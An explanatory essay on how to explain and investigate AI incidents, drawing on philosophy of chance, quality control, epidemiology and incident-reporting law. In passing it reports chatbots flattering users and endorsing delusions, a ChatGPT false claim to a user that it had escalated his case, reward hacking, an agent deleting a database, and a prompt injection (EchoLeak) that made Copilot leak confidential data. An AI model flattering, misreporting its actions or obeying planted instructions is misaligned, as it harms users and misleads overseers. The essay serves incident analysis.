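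Some philosophers continued to defend a version of Hempel's requirement. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepted most of the criticisms of Hempel but still held that an explanation must make probable what it explains. In his example, a coin's fairness explains why ten tosses produced at least one tail, which has a chance of 1,023 in 1,024. Applied to chatbots, this would mean that tendencies explain totals. If 100 people send prompt A, the chance that the trained model flatters at least one of them is

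1 − 0.88¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9997%

The tendency would then explain why the model flattered somebody, but not why it flattered any particular person.

An even stricter view requires an explanation to show that the event had to happen. Only deductive explanations would then count, a restriction Salmon calls untenable in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, given the strong evidence from physics that the universe is not deterministic.

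Railton's approach is more useful for incidents. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, each conversation had a 3 in a million chance of harm after the training change. If an explanation had to make an event probable, none of the 300 cases could be explained individually, however much an investigator knew about the model and the conversations.

### Why not the candid answer?

A person who sends prompt A and gets flattery might ask the narrower question of why the model wasn't candid this time, when it gives a candid reply 88 times out of 100.

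Lewis separates plain questions, such as "Why did this happen?", from contrastive ones, such as "Why did this happen rather than that?" He visited Melbourne in 1979 because he liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. This answers the plain question but doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, since he would have had the same reasons for going to any of them. The explanation for that is that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him.

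Lewis argues that we can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than an alternative. A contrastive explanation has to cite something in the history of the actual outcome that would have been missing from the history of the alternative, and there is no such thing when the outcome was a matter of chance. Everything that came before the flattering reply to prompt A, including the training, the weights and the user's message, would also have come before a candid one.

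Lewis adds that this holds whatever the probabilities are. Flattery is the usual reply to prompt B, so it is less surprising, but the other 23% of replies have the same history. A strong tendency therefore explains why a reply was flattering rather than candid no better than a weak one, as long as the reply is still partly a matter of chance.

Training cut the odds against flattery on prompt A from 24 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so it does bear on the choice between flattery and candor when this model is compared with a different one. The alternative in a contrastive question determines what can answer it. In Lipton's example, what explains why Johnson rather than Christie won a race may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won.

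| Why did the model flatter this user, rather than… | What could explain it |
|---|---|
| reply candidly, as it usually does to this prompt? | Only the random draw |
| reply candidly, as the old model would have done with the same draw? | The training change |
| reply candidly, as it did to another user? | A difference in context, such as a memory profile, or the draw |

People who argue about an incident may have different alternatives in mind without saying so. According to *Explanation and determination* (2011), philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve a contrast, which often goes unstated. When a developer says that a model flattered someone because of its training, the implied contrast is usually with an earlier or better version of the model. The person it flattered may be asking why they got flattery when others who asked the same question got a candid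 reply. The developer's explanation can be true without answering that question.

Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, doubts that Lewis's distinction removes the whole difficulty. He argues that even if a chance event has a substantial explanation, it still happens, in a sense, for no reason.

### A draw that is not really random

Sampling complicates both Railton's account and Lewis's, because the seed usually fixes the random numbers in advance. Railton restricts his account to processes that are random in themselves, such as radioactive decay. He writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." On a strict reading, the 12% explains nothing about a reply generated from a seed.

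That seems too strict for a language model. Railton is concerned with probabilities that only summarize how often something happens and play no part in producing it, but the sampler's probabilities help produce the reply. In the simplified version of prompt A, in which one number decides whether the model flatters, the software compares that number with a boundary at 0.12. The weights and the context set the boundary, which would be in the same place however the software obtained the number.

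With the numbers fixed, Lewis's contrastive question also has an answer. If the number was 0.07, the model flattered the user rather than replying candidly because 0.07 is below 0.12, whereas 0.50 would have produced a candid reply. This explanation is correct but hardly worth knowing, because the number had no connection with the user, the subject or anything the developer intended, and changing it would not make the next conversation safer. Lewis notes that an explanation can be true and well supported without being the sort of information the person wanted.

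### The classroom that admits only readers

Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about natural selection. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober described a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. That child can read because parents and teachers taught them. Sober argued that natural selection, like the admission rule, explains why most members of a population have a trait, while inheritance and development explain why a particular organism has it.

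If reward training worked the same way, it would explain why so many of a model's replies are flattering, but not why any particular reply is flattering.

Karen Neander objected that natural selection is cumulative and so does more than filter. Suppose a trait requires two mutations, and the second occurs in one birth in a million. If a thousand animals in a generation of a million carry the first mutation, the expected number with both is 0.001. If selection has already spread the first mutation to the whole generation, the expected number is 1, a thousand times higher. Selection for the first mutation has therefore made the full trait more likely to arise, and Neander concluded that this selection helps to explain why the animals that later inherit the trait have it.

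Sober's defenders reply that this explains why such animals exist, which is a different question. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, restates Sober's claim as a contrast: selection cannot explain why an organism has its traits rather than that same organism having different ones. Helgeson argues that a prominent criticism by Bence Nanay does not address this claim.

*The negative view of natural selection* (Birch 2012) criticizes arguments on both sides. One argument against Sober assumes that whatever helps to explain why an organism exists also helps to explain why it has each of its traits. Birch points out that, if this were true, he could explain his opposable thumb by saying that his ancestors benefited from having an appendix. He also rejects an influential argument for Sober's conclusion because it relies on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation.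 On that argument, what natural selection can explain would depend on whether an organism could have had different origins and still been the same individual, which would be surprising for a biological theory.

That problem of identity is easier to avoid with a chatbot, because an investigator can ask about the user's message instead of the reply. A candid reply would arguably not have been the same reply as the flattering one, just as a child of different parents would arguably not have been the same child. But the same message could have gone to a model with different training, so it makes sense to ask why it got a flattering reply rather than a candid one.

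### Choosing a reply and changing the model

One way of using a reward closely resembles Sober's classroom. In best-of-several selection, a model writes several drafts of a reply, and the user sees only the one that scores highest. Suppose the starting model writes 16 drafts in reply to prompt A, each with a 4% chance of being flattering, and the scoring always favors flattery. The chance that the user sees a flattering reply is

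1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 48%

Selection has made flattery 12 times as likely to reach the user without changing how the model writes. As Sober would say, selection doesn't explain why any particular draft is flattering.

Yet the scoring can explain very well why a particular user received flattery. Suppose that exactly one of the 16 drafts was flattering. The scoring explains why the user saw that draft rather than one of the 15 candid ones, whereas a random choice would have picked it only one time in 16. A tendency could not provide this contrastive explanation. Sober's admission rule likewise explains why a child who can read is in the room rather than one who cannot. To explain a flattering reply this way, an investigator would need the rejected drafts or their scores, which a transcript doesn't include.

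Reward training instead changes the model that writes every later reply. It is more like a school that teaches its pupils to read than one that turns away those who can't. Training can therefore explain why this particular model has a 12% chance of flattering a user who sends prompt A, rather than still having a 4% chance. For dispositions, Neander's side of the analogy fits better, and the argument about identity has little force because developers can compare the model before and after training.

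Training can be cumulative in Neander's sense too, because a reward can strengthen only what the model already produces. Suppose one flattering reply in 1,000 endorses a delusion and plain replies never do. At a flattery rate of 4%, a million training replies to prompts like A will contain about 40 endorsements. If earlier training has raised the rate to 12%, they will contain about 120, so later training will have three times as many chances to reward them. Rewarding mild flattery early on could therefore help explain a much worse habit that no one rewarded at the start.

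None of this explains the result of a single draw. Training moved the boundary on prompt A from 0.04 to 0.12, but it doesn't affect which number is drawn. How much this leaves unexplained depends on the user's context. If a long conversation and a memory profile had raised the chance of flattery to 100%, every draw would have produced it, and the weights and context together would explain why the user didn't get a candid reply. On prompt A, though, the same model would have given a candid reply on 88 of every 100 draws.

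## What an investigation gains and loses by stopping at tendencies

When users receive flattering replies by chance, studying one of their conversations may teach a developer little about protecting the next user. It also takes time and requires reading private messages. An investigator who has found the incentive behind a higher rate of such replies therefore has practical reasons to stop there, and quality control and epidemiology offer stronger reasons.

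### Correcting for chance

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the Bell telephone companies, studied why factory parts of the same design differ. Some of the variation came from the many small influences always present in the process, and some from particular events, such as a tool breaking. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who spread Shewhart's ideas, called these common causes and special causes.

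Removing a special cause requires finding out what happened. Common causes produce the good items as well as the bad ones, so reducing the variation from them requires changing the process. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming estimated from experience that 94% of problems came from the system and 6% from special causes.

Flattery on prompt A looks like common-cause variation, since the same weights and context produce the 12 flattering replies and the 88 candid ones. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 replies to prompt A every week. It should expect 120 flattering ones, with a standard deviation of

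√(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 10.3

Shewhart's control chart sets limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, here about 89 and 151. A week with 135 flattering replies falls within these limits and needs no explanation of its own, but if a week has 400, the developer should look for something that changed.

Deming used a funnel to demonstrate what happens when people correct for every fluctuation. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark on a table, and the marbles scatter around the mark even though the funnel stays still. To try to improve their aim, the person then moves the funnel after each drop by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction. If the first marble lands 3 cm to the right, they move the funnel 3 cm to the left. If the next marble's random error is 2 cm to the left, it lands 5 cm from the mark instead of 2.

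Sometimes the correction helps, but on average it does harm. Call the random errors of two successive drops e₁ and e₂, each with variance σ². With a fixed funnel, the second marble misses by e₂. With the correction, the funnel stands at −e₁, so the marble misses by e₂ − e₁. The errors are independent, so their variances add:

variance of (e₂ − e₁) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The same holds for every later drop, because each correction leaves the funnel displaced by exactly the latest error. The variance doubles, so the typical miss grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Likewise, a developer who adjusted the reward each week to cancel the previous week's excess flattery would raise the standard deviation from 10.3 to about 14.5.

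The argument against responding to single incidents applies best to behavior that can go wrong in two directions. A developer who tells a model to challenge users after one flattering reply, then to be kinder after one harsh reply, is reacting to chance variation and can make the model's replies more erratic. But deleting a database has no opposite error. Giving an agent's tests a temporary database, as in ROGUE-AI's matched control, removes a hazard without making another mistake more likely, so it is worth doing even after one incident.

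A stable rate may also be unacceptable. If a 12% rate of flattery is too high, Deming would advise changing the process that produces it, and a training-incentive explanation helps identify what to change.

### Sick individuals and sick populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made a related distinction in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). He separated the causes of cases, which explain why one London civil servant has higher blood pressure than another, from the causes of incidence, which explain why London civil servants as a group have higher blood pressure than Kenyan nomads. The two can be completely different. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose observed, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that it was a genetic disease, because smoking, despite causing most cases, would not distinguish the sick from the healthy.

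A model that flatters everyone could go unnoticed in the same way. Comparing harmed users with unharmed ones would reveal earlier illness, drug use and isolation, because these differ between users. To see the model's contribution, investigators would have to compare its users with people who used another model or none. Investigators who look only for what was unusual about a case are therefore likely to blame the user.

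Rose also argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Take the 100 million conversations that led to 300 cases of harm, and suppose the risk was uneven:

| Conversations | Risk per million | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million with vulnerable users | 102 | 102 |
| 99 million others | 2 | 198 |

A safeguard that halved the risk for vulnerable users would prevent 51 cases. A training change that cut everyone's risk by a third would prevent 100, although it would lower the risk in an ordinary conversation by less than one in a million. A measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

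The result depends on how concentrated the risk is. If the vulnerable users' risk were 201 per million and everyone else's were 1, there would still be 300 cases, but the safeguard and the training change would each prevent about 100. A developer can make this comparison only after someone has noticed what sets the high-risk conversations apart, and people often notice this in individual cases. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) points out that doctors first recognized AIDS through reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men.

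### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Someone who saw only the replies could plausibly have attributed this to training. xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X, where such claims circulate, so the model might have learned to repeat them.

xAI reported a special cause instead. It said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization early on May 14. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote its statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". If that is correct, looking for the fault in the training data would have wasted time while the bad instruction stayed in place.

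On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the code around the model, which had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions. These included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions.

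The company added that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which such experiments cannot establish. They can show that Grok would not have written those posts without the instructions. But another model given the same instructions might not have praised Hitler, in which case Grok's training was necessary too. Testing this would require giving the instructions to several models. Blaming a special cause can be as convenient for a developer as blaming a tendency, because it suggests that the product itself is sound.

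Several special causes can also share a common cause. In February 2025, an xAI executive blamed an employee for giving Grok an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring, yet the July update still reached users. Three such failures in six months suggest a problem with how xAI controlled changes to Grok's instructions, and neither the model's training nor any single edit would explain that problem.

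Grok's failures were conspicuous, but a special cause that affects few conversations can go undetected if the developer checks only the overall rate. Suppose the developer checks 1,000 replies to prompt A in a week, and a fault in a memory feature makes flattery certain in 10 of them. The expected number of flattering replies rises from 120 to about 129, well within the control limits of 89 and 151. The developer would attribute all of them to the usual tendency and miss a fault that could have been repaired.

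### What a general account leaves out

Incidents that look alike in a database can need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, with similar harms. Unexpected braking triggered one, and in the other the car misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification would attribute both collisions to a difference between training and road conditions, and omit the distinction an engineer needs to choose the right repair.

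A general account also leaves out safeguards. Sycophancy does not explain why OpenAI had not connected its classifiers to its safety process when Allan Brooks was talking to ChatGPT, or why support sent generic replies to his messages. Reward hacking does not explain why staff let a test continue after finding its agents using a message board, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Both failures can be fixed without retraining.

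Someone who was injured after reading ChatGPT's advice and refusing a drug may want to know whether a note from an earlier chat influenced the reply, whether a warning failed to appear, and whether the same thing could happen to them again. "Our training made the model too agreeable" doesn't answer these questions, even if it is true and the company has fixed the training.

A general explanation can also draw attention away from the people who made decisions. For example, "human feedback teaches models to flatter" describes an industry-wide problem but leaves out that OpenAI released the April 2025 update after expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. This can happen even when the developer isn't trying to avoid blame.

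### Where an inquiry stops

Every event has earlier causes, so an investigator tracing an accident backwards has to stop somewhere. In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen examined how people choose where to stop, and called their conventions stop rules. People may stop because the evidence runs out. Otherwise they tend to stop at a cause that is familiar enough to seem a reasonable explanation and that they know how to fix.

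Stop rules help explain why so many inquiries used to end with an operator's mistake. A mistake is a familiar explanation, and an employer can retrain or dismiss the person who made it. The conclusion may be true, but it depends on the investigator's habits and options as well as the evidence.

Rasmussen added that the right place to stop an investigation depends on its purpose. Someone assigning responsibility looks for a person who had control over their actions, while someone improving a system looks for a change that would prevent similar accidents, which may be far removed from any blameworthy act.

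"The reward favored it" fits the description of a stopping point because researchers have documented sycophancy for years, and developers know how to change a reward or restore an older model. This explanation is better than "operator error" in one respect, since it directs the inquiry to the process rather than to the last person who handled it. But the inquiry can still end too early. An investigator might also ask who chose the reward, why nobody tested for its effect, and what part the context, the safeguards and the person who read the reply played afterward.

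Investigators can also choose the wrong incentive because it is familiar, as OLMo 3's developers would have done if they had blamed human raters for the model's sycophancy. OpenAI set a better precedent in its goblin investigation by comparing the rewards for outputs with and without creatures before settling on one signal. A developer that cites a reward as the cause should be able to report a similar comparison. If it can't, it probably stopped investigating because the explanation was familiar.

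### Frameworks for investigating incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for incidents involving AI agents that makes it harder to stop at training. It divides contributing factors into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the software that connects the model to its tools.
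- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool that fails or a web page with malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out an action incorrectly.

The system and context give rise to the cognitive error, which is closest to the harm in the causal chain. "Cognitive" here describes a fault that an investigator can see in the agent's outputs, and it doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

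A reward is thus one possible system factor, and system factors are one of the three groups. Grok's altered prompt would also count as a system factor, so the grouping does not separate long-standing causes from recent changes. To tell these apart, an investigator needs a dated log of changes, which Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep.

The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public record shows that Copilot's software failed to filter the email and that the instructions came from an attacker. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognized it as suspect and obeyed anyway. Those errors might need different fixes, and telling them apart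 would require the logs and any reasoning the model wrote out.

M-CARE borrows the case report from medicine. Its 13 sections include the model and its instructions, the circumstances of the observation, the findings, alternative diagnoses and a plan for follow-up. The alternative diagnoses section is the most useful for resisting a familiar explanation, because the writer has to consider what else could have produced the behavior. Jeong also grades the evidence for each case. Of the first 20 cases, eight rest on anecdotes or an AI system's own account, 11 on partly controlled observation or published work, and one on a controlled experiment. No independent group has replicated any of them.

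Even so, Jeong attributes seven of the 20 cases to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Five of the seven come from a single agent's reports about itself. In one, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days, asked no clarifying questions, and interpreted 54% correctly. It suggested that its training had penalized signs of uncertainty. Nobody compared the agent with a differently trained version, and agents' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable.

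That case also describes a month of conduct, and another covers the whole GPT-4o update. M-CARE's "cases" often describe one system's tendencies rather than incidents. An investigator could use the format for a single dated event, but would have to add the context of the person involved and what happened to them afterwards.

### What the law requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. It also explains that one reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people report their own mistakes more readily if they don't expect a fine, but holding companies responsible requires penalties.

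American aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential system for voluntary reports, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate, investigates accidents. The board's work also shows that reconstructing a single accident can help people learn as much as it helps them assign blame.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate. Before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a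 later evaluation of the causes.

That last rule only partly protects evidence. It requires notice before the alteration, but the article doesn't expressly oblige the provider to keep a copy of the original system. The reporting rules formally took effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments the EU published in July (available on EUR-Lex) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 therefore probably applies to few systems, if any, for now. The European Commission has issued draft guidance and a report template to help providers prepare.

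A separate duty in Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the law considers a systemic risk, to document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce the conflict that Wei and Heim describe.

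A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can fulfil this duty. Signatories commit to reporting the chain of events and a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. A statement that training rewarded flattery would not meet that standard. Signatories must also report relevant patterns, including data on near misses, so they have to provide evidence about tendencies as well as the incident.

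The root-cause analysis can come late. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and may omit the analysis. The final report is due up to 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but the code's reporting rules do not expressly require them to keep the model version or complete logs. The July amendments partly fill this gap by letting the EU's AI Office order a company that develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, to retain the data needed to assess compliance with the law. Such an order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

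Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents of this kind may not be. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The answers would help a regulator judge a company's overall risk, but they might not explain what caused any one incident.

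California's SB 53 requires less detail about causes. According to Wei and Heim, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and it provides a hotline for the public. As enacted in September 2025, it gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain description, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require developers to analyze the root cause or preserve logs. It also concentrates on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so a death like Adam Raine's would probably fall outside it.

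### When to reconstruct a single case

A developer with 300 harmful conversations cannot reconstruct them all, and often has no need to. It could decide how far to go as follows:

1. **Save the evidence before fixing anything.** Copy the full context, the settings and the tool results, and keep the model version. An urgent fix can follow within minutes, but some of this material may be impossible to recover later.
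2. **Identify the decision that depends on the answer.** To decide whether to reverse a training change, compare the old and new models on prompts like those in the incidents. A rate comparison is sufficient if every plausible cause of the individual cases would lead to the same decision.
3. **Reconstruct the case if more depends on it.** This applies if someone died or suffered irreversible harm, if compensation or blame turns on the cause, if the behavior began suddenly, or if a safeguard should have stopped it. It also applies if the training account would not have predicted the behavior, as with ChatGPT's false assurance to Brooks that it had escalated his conversation.
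4. **Reconstruct a few ordinary cases at random.** If a tenth of the 300 share an unrecorded trigger, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.
5. **Compare the case with the tendency.** Suppose the model flatters in 12% of replies to similar prompts. If it flatters in 12 of 100 re-runs of the original context, nothing suggests that this context was special. If it flatters in 90, something in the context raised the rate, and the investigator should change one element at a time to find it.
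6. **Leave the cause open if the records are missing.** The developer can still report the tendency, together with the fact that it could not establish what caused this incident.

The records have to exist before anyone knows which conversation will matter.

| Question | Records that help answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model usually behave this way? | Earlier model versions, and counts that include harmless conversations |
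| Had something just changed? | A dated log of changes to the model, its instructions, software and tools |
| What led to this output? | The full context, model version, sampling settings and tool results |
| Why did nothing stop it? | Alerts, the results of automatic checks, and what staff decided |
| How did the output lead to harm? | The user's later messages and any correspondence with support |

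Keeping all of this indefinitely would be expensive and would put users' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend storing complete logs for a limited period, which would be extended if an incident needs investigation and would be longer from the start for agents doing riskier work, such as handling someone's money. When they wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. Under a 30-day limit, a person who took two months to connect an injury with a conversation would usually find that the logs had been deleted.
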